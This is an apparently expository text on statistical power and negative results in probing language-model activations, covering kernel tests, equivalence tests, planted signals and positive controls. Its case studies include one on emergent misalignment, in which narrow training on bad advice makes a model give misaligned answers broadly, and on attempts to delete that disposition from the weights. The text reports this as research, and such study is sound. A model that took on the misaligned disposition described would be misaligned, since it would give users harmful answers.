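average similarity among positives + average similarity among negatives − 2 × average similarity between the classes

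With this kernel, its true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Shuffling the labels gives a valid threshold.

The kernel test has poor power when the difference is hidden among thousands of noisy dimensions. With 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, the squared distance between two examples is about 8,192, with a standard deviation of only 181. If the bandwidth h is set to the typical distance, as is the usual default, the kernel is almost a straight line over this narrow range, so the test becomes nearly equivalent to the direct test of means. It needs about 900 examples to detect a shift with a separation of 1, and it can barely detect differences that leave the means equal.

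The next table applies this to the irony example when every coordinate also has independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The figures are approximate and are for a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%.

| Test | Examples needed |
| --- | --- |
| Product of the right two coordinates | 20 |
| Maximum test over all 8.4 million products of two coordinates | 150 |
| Kernel test on 50 dimensions that include both features | 3,000 |
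| Kernel test on all 4,096 dimensions | 1.8 million |

A much narrower kernel would reduce the last figure, perhaps to tens of thousands, but the researcher would have to choose the kernel's width in advance or on separate data. Searching all products takes surprisingly little data, but it works only if each feature occupies a single coordinate, which is unlikely in the residual stream.

If a researcher can name the two features that interact, the most efficient approach is to train a linear probe for each and test the product of the probes' scores. If not, the researcher can standardise the coordinates, reduce the activations to a few dozen dimensions without using labels, and then run the kernel test. This second approach fails if the features lie outside those dimensions.

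### Curved representations

The formulas also treat activation space as flat. Hai and Li asked what happens if a concept instead lies on a curved surface, such as a sphere. A linear probe depends on the straight-line distance between the classes, which passes through the inside of the sphere and is shorter than the distance along the surface. If the sphere has curvature κ, its radius is 1/√κ. Two points a distance r apart along the surface are then separated by a straight line of length

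c = (2/√κ) sin(√κ·r/2)

The straight-line distance between the classes can't exceed the sphere's diameter, 2/√κ, so a linear probe's AUC is at most about Φ(√2/(√κ·σ)), where σ is the noise along the line between the classes. With κ = 4 and σ = 1, the diameter is 1 and the maximum AUC is about 0.76. Points on opposite sides of that sphere are 1.57 apart along the surface. If the noise affected only positions along the surface, a non-linear probe that measured this distance could reach an AUC of 0.87.

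Hai and Li simulated classes on spheres, with equal noise in every direction of the surrounding space, and found that non-linear probes recovered almost none of this loss. Whenever curvature lowered AUC by more than 0.02, kernel and neural-network probes did no better than the linear one. Even a scoring rule that used exact distances along the true sphere had an AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe. This kind of noise also blurs an example's position on the sphere, so knowing the shape of the surface no longer helps.

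There is little evidence that curvature limits probes on real models. Hai and Li's linear probes had an AUC of 1.00 on sentences that all carried the concept, so curvature did not limit them there. On simulated surfaces with known curvature, Hai and Li's estimates were typically off by 17%, and by up to 28%, so they drew only qualitative conclusions about language models.

### Estimating signal strength without labels

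It would be useful to estimate a concept's separation before paying for labels. If the noise were equal in every direction, this would be possible, because two separated classes stretch the cloud of activations along the line between them. Hai and Li define a *concentration index* as

β = (λ₁ − λ̄) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

where λ₁ is the largest variance along any principal component and λ̄ is the average over all d components. Under equal noise, a formula converts β and the purity into the separation s.

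This index failed on real activations. Its rank correlation with the AUC of trained probes ranged from −0.34 to 0.36 at a fixed purity and was 0.09 when pooled over all purities. The direction of largest variance in a language model's activations is usually unrelated to the concept. If one raw coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have 1, the formula gives a separation of about 200 for a fully marked dataset, even if no concept is present.

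Hai and Li report a better correlation, 0.88, when they use their formulas for separation and purity to convert the index to a predicted AUC. But at any fixed purity, the predicted AUC always rises with the index, so the conversion can't improve the ranking within a purity level. The improvement must come from the purities, which the researchers had set themselves. The cross-fitted separation, which uses labels, had a rank correlation of 0.76 with AUC at a purity of 0.5, so even a small labelled pilot study is a better guide to signal strength than the shape of the unlabelled data.

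## Planning a study and reading a negative result

When a probe fails to beat chance, either the activations hold no signal the probe could have used, or the study was too small or too badly designed to find one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* recommends calling a model "unbiased" only when the study had enough power, and otherwise calling the study "underpowered". To tell which applies, a researcher has to know how large a signal needed to be for the study to detect it.

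### The minimum detectable effect

For most tests, the minimum detectable effect is a multiple of the estimate's standard error:

minimum detectable effect = (z for the level + z for the power) × standard error

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the multiple is 2.49, as before. For a two-sided test it is 2.80, the value that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as graders, uses for its null results. With 300 balanced held-out examples, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.033, so the smallest AUC detectable with the one-sided test is about 0.583.

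A researcher can calculate this figure from the design alone, before seeing any results. Once the results are in, a confidence interval is more informative. Suppose two studies with 300 examples each measure AUCs of 0.49 and 0.55. Neither is significant, because the threshold is 0.555. But the upper 95% confidence limit is 0.545 for the first study and 0.605 for the second, so the second result is still compatible with the signal that the study had 80% power to detect.

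### Equivalence tests

The null hypothesis of an ordinary test is that there is no signal, and a noisy study easily fails to reject it. An *equivalence test* instead takes as its null hypothesis that the signal is at least as large as some margin, so noise makes it harder to conclude that the signal is smaller than that. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against an upper margin and one against a lower margin. At the 5% level, both reject if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. For the held-out AUC of a newly trained probe, usually only the upper margin matters.

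Large studies need equivalence tests too. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for an ordinary significance test to detect a departure from chance too small to matter. The paper instead reports the smallest equivalence margin its data support, which is the distance of the measured AUC from 0.5 plus 1.645 standard errors.

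A margin calculated from the data shows which effects the study excludes, but not whether the remaining ones are negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* therefore calls such margins exclusion bounds. One of its replications, with 33 items, found a near-zero effect of −0.08 standard deviations, but the data excluded only effects beyond ±0.43, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.59. The paper recommends reading such a result as inconclusive.

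*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of confounds in a sycophancy benchmark, required in advance that a confirmed null rule out effects larger than ±4.5 percentage points. One comparison, on 196 items with free-form answers from Qwen3-4B, met this standard, and the paper reports it as its only confirmed null. The same comparison with multiple-choice answers had fewer items and could rule out only effects larger than ±15.2 points, so the paper leaves it unresolved.

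Showing that a probe's signal is below a given size takes as much data as detecting a signal of that size. If a probe's true AUC is 0.50, showing that it is below 0.55 with 80% power takes about 825 held-out examples, the same number as detecting an AUC of 0.55. Showing that it is below 0.52 takes about 5,150. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this standard to claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. It labels a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if the evaluation had fewer examples than the equivalence test requires.

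### What the bound covers

A concept's signal can be stronger than a trained probe's AUC suggests, so an upper limit on that AUC does not directly limit the signal. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,400 examples with d = 4,096 and shows that its AUC is below 0.55. In the equal-noise model from earlier, a concept with a separation of 0.79 would give this probe an AUC of 0.55, because most of the probe's weights would be noise, while the best linear probe would have an AUC of 0.71. The study has therefore excluded only concepts that the best linear probe would detect with an AUC above 0.71.

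The bound also applies only to the family of probes, layers, token positions and kind of text tested. A study can support the claim that there is no signal larger than x for linear probes at these layers, but no single test can show that the concept is absent, because that claim covers every probe anyone might try.

A researcher can extend the bound by checking whether other probes do better. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) describes an equivalence test that compares linear probes with MLPs across ten models. The two count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their average difference in partial correlation lies within ±0.03. Each model counts as one observation, so even if the average difference were zero, the standard deviation of the difference across models would have to be below about 0.05 to pass the test.

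The same distinction applies outside language models. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, tried to predict listeners' physiological responses from sound, and no method reached a third of the attainable performance. They did not measure whether more labelled data would help, so they report only that every method they tried failed and do not claim that the information is absent. Another of their experiments supports this caution. Their acoustic features predicted perceived happiness in music much worse than other emotions, until they added 39 features describing key and harmony. The correlation for happiness then rose by 0.13, compared with an average of 0.045 for the other seven ratings.

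### Power after the fact, and small pilots

After a negative result, researchers sometimes calculate the study's power by treating the observed effect as the true one. This adds no information, because the answer depends only on the p-value. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, p = 0.05 gives an "observed power" of 50%, p = 0.20 gives 21% and p = 0.50 gives 5%. Every non-significant result therefore appears underpowered, even if the study had a million examples. Power is informative only for an effect size chosen independently of the observed result, such as the smallest signal that would matter.

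Small pilot studies give poor estimates of that effect size. Suppose a probe's true AUC is 0.60, so a study needs 206 held-out examples, and a pilot has 40. The pilot's estimate has a standard error of about 0.09. If the estimate is one standard error too low, at 0.51, the formula gives a sample size of about 20,000, and if it is one standard error too high, at 0.69, the formula gives 57.

The problem gets worse if researchers follow up only on significant pilots. With 40 examples, a pilot is significant only if it measures an AUC above 0.65, so every significant pilot overstates a true AUC of 0.60. On average, these pilots measure about 0.71. A follow-up planned for 0.71 would use 47 examples, which gives a power of about 32% when the true AUC is 0.60.

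*An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026), a biosensing study, recommends using small pilot effects to set up several planning scenarios instead of treating them as known. For probes, pilots are more useful for estimating other quantities in the power calculation, such as the correlation between tokens from the same conversation or the share of passages that contain the concept.

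### A study planned from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations encode a concept at any of ten layers. The smallest separation they care about is 0.5, at which the best linear probe would be about 60% accurate. They set the significance level at 5% and the power at 80%, and use equal numbers of examples with each label. The table adds one complication at a time, using the formulas from earlier sections.

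| Design | What changes | Scored examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every example carries the concept's signal, and the direction is known | Expected AUC of 0.638 | 108 |
| Only 30% of examples carry it | Expected AUC falls to 0.542 | 1,170 |
| Scores pooled over cross-validation folds | Allow for 1.4 times the spread, so 1.4² times the examples | 2,300 |
| Ten layers | Bonferroni level of 0.5% for each layer | 4,350 |

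Of these complications, low purity increases the amount of data needed by far the most. If the researcher can tell which passages carry evidence of the label and drops the rest, the final figure falls from 4,350 to about 400. Testing ten layers adds much less, and guessing a single layer is risky. In GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, Hai and Li compared probes at every layer at a purity of 0.3. The last layer was never the best, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and attribute.

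The calculation underestimates the data needed because it uses the AUC of the best possible probe, whereas a study that needs cross-validation has to train its own. If the noise were equal in all 4,096 dimensions, the direction learned from 80% of the 4,350 examples would be almost entirely noise. The study's power at any one layer would be about 1%, barely above the false positive rate of 0.5%. Reaching 80% power would take about 64,000 examples, or about 12,000 if the concept and nearly all of the noise lay in 100 dimensions.

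Purity matters for training as well as testing, so dropping the unmarked passages would reduce the 64,000 examples needed to about 5,800. Using a direction from another dataset would reduce the number even more. Answering the same question can therefore take from a hundred examples to tens of thousands, depending on what the researcher already knows.

The calculation also doesn't account for wrong labels, correlated passages, heavy-tailed scores or unequal covariances. Formulas can correct for some of these, but multiplying many correction factors together gives an unreliable answer.

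### Planting a signal in real activations

Simulation can account for these complications at once. The researcher adds an artificial signal to real activations and measures how often the planned analysis finds it:

1. Collect activations from text like the study's, with the same number of conversations and the same number of passages in each.
2. Assign random labels in the way the study will, for instance one per conversation or one positive in each pair.
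3. Choose a direction and a size, and shift the activations of a fraction α of the examples, where α is the expected purity. Positives move half the distance one way along the direction, and negatives move half the distance the other way.
4. Run the whole analysis, including any choice of layer or penalty, and record whether it reports a signal.
5. Repeat with new labels several hundred times. The share of runs that report a signal is the power.

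With 400 runs, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points. Runs with a shift of zero give the false positive rate. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest shift the analysis detects in 80% of runs. It accounts for the power lost by having to train the probe.

The direction chosen can change the result considerably, because a ridge-penalised probe favours directions along which activations vary a lot. Directions of concepts the model is known to represent are probably more realistic than random ones, and trying several shows how much the result depends on the choice.

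*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, planted one strong signal to check that the code worked and a series of weaker ones to estimate the probability of detection. According to the paper, the resulting 80% detection threshold is on the simulation's own scale and can't be compared directly with signal strengths in real recordings.

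Adding a known signal to the data can reveal that a test was weak. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) added one at several strengths to measurements from 148 training checkpoints and repeated its whole analysis at each strength. The analysis reliably distinguished the added signal from a placebo only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal already in the measurements, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

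Simulations are most useful before the main experiment, while the design can still change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied why training a model on narrow bad advice can make it misaligned on unrelated questions. Nadaf ran six kinds of simulation beforehand, and three led to changes. One showed that the percentage of misaligned answers was a fragile measure because the grading model used only about ten distinct scores, so Nadaf made the average score the primary measure.

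### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a signal that the analysis should find. If the analysis misses it, a negative result for the concept of interest is uninformative. For this reason, *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits methods for steering models through their activations, presents its positive controls before its other results. The researchers chose these controls before they had access to the confirmation data.

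One kind of positive control is a concept that the model is known to represent, such as the tense of a sentence. The researcher tests it with the same analysis and the same number of examples as the target concept. But if the control is much easier to detect than the target, detecting it shows only that the code works. An analysis that detects tense with an AUC of 0.99 may still miss a concept whose best achievable AUC is 0.60.

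Flipping some labels at random makes a control harder. If a fixed probe has an AUC of A on balanced classes and the researcher flips a fraction f of the labels in each, the expected AUC becomes

0.5 + (1 − 2f)(A − 0.5)

Flipping 40% of the labels lowers a concept's AUC from 0.95 to 0.59. The control then has a known effect size close to the target's, and the model's activations are unchanged.

An artificial signal can also show whether a method can produce a result that would contradict the researcher. Nadaf tested whether a model's loss is unusually flat along certain directions, meaning that it grows with the fourth power of the distance instead of the square. The method measured an exponent of 4.00 on an artificial direction with fourth-power growth, and about 2.00 on every real direction. This is convincing evidence against flatness because the method could have detected it.

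### Case study: an absence that depended on the unit

Nadaf also asked whether a model's general disposition to give misaligned answers can be deleted without damaging its ability to portray bad characters. This experiment changes the model instead of probing it, but the same logic applies to its negative result. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf found a direction for the disposition at each of three layers, removed whatever it shared with the ability to portray bad characters, and deleted the remaining direction from the weights that write to those layers.

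The effect was measured with two scores, both based on how much more probability the model assigned to one text than to another. The misalignment score covered 195 rows of prompts and answers, and the character score covered 120. The misalignment score fell by 0.23 and the character score by 0.46, so the deletion did not selectively reduce misalignment. The fall in the misalignment score minus the fall in the character score was −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 0.35.

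The interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139 standard deviations, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335. Because the whole interval fell within the ±0.4 band that Nadaf had fixed in advance, Nadaf could conclude, counting by rows, that any selective effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

However, the 195 rows contained only 75 different prompts, and the 120 rows only 24 different items. When Nadaf repeated the calculation with prompts as the unit, the interval extended beyond the band and the minimum detectable effect rose above 0.4. It would be nearly 0.7 if rows that share a prompt or item added no information. Nadaf therefore keeps only the weaker conclusion that the test found no selective effect, and sets no limit on how large an undetected effect could be.

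The limit of 0.4 standard deviations was loose even for rows. Comparing the two versions of the interval shows that one standard deviation is about 2.5 points on the original scale, so the limit allowed differences of up to 1.0 point. That is more than twice the effect of the positive control, in which deleting the whole disposition direction lowered the misalignment score by only about 0.4 points.

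### Case study: had the instrument or the signal failed?

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a model represents options it is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B-it read descriptions of small graphs and chose between two starting actions, A and B. A probe then used the activation from just before the answer to identify which of six states lay two steps along the path the model did not choose. It scored each candidate by combining the activation with the fixed word vectors of the candidate's label. A pair of related graphs counted as correct only if the probe was right about both, which would happen by chance in 1 of 36 pairs (2.8%).

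Sion fixed the analysis in advance and required at least 180 pairs from 100 graph families. The final test exceeded both minimums, with 293 pairs from 200 families. The probe was right on 2.0% of pairs, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 3.8%. A baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%. The interval nearly rules out useful performance by this probe, but it doesn't show why the probe failed.

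Sion found on separate development data that linear probes could read the model's choice from the activations with 97–100% accuracy, depending on the layer. But the original probe couldn't reliably identify even states on the chosen path whose labels appeared in the prompt. The original probe didn't work, so its result was no evidence about rejected options.

Replacing the fixed word vectors with activations from where the model read each label raised accuracy on pairs to about 69%. But that depth had only two states, one on each path. A control that identified the chosen state and picked the other one was right on 82% of pairs, so the new probe might have been using the same shortcut.

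Sion therefore built new pairs of graphs in which the rejected path had two possible continuations, only one of which led to a reward. The correct continuation differed between the two graphs in each pair, but the model's choice and the activations for the candidate labels were identical, so a decoder that used only those could be right at most half the time.

This time, Sion required the probe to pass a positive control: it had to identify a state on the chosen path from twelve candidates with at least 80% accuracy. In the first run it reached 39.9%, so Sion classified its 47.9% accuracy on the rejected path as inconclusive. With more training data and a layer selected using the positive control, the probe passed the control with 88.6% accuracy on new families and identified the continuation of the chosen path with 75.6% accuracy. On the rejected path, its accuracy was 52.1%, with an interval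 from 48.0% to 55.7% and p = 0.18.

This second negative result is much more informative than the original one, because the probe could read similar information about the chosen path. The result makes an accuracy above about 56% unlikely for this probe on these graphs. It doesn't rule out a weaker signal or one in a form the probe can't read, and Sion treats the result as exploratory.

Sion considered a final test with 600 new families but estimated that its power would be only about 35% if the true accuracy was 52%. By the same estimate, reaching 80% power would take about 1,900 families. Sion decided not to run the 600-family test because another failure could easily have been mistaken for a general refutation.
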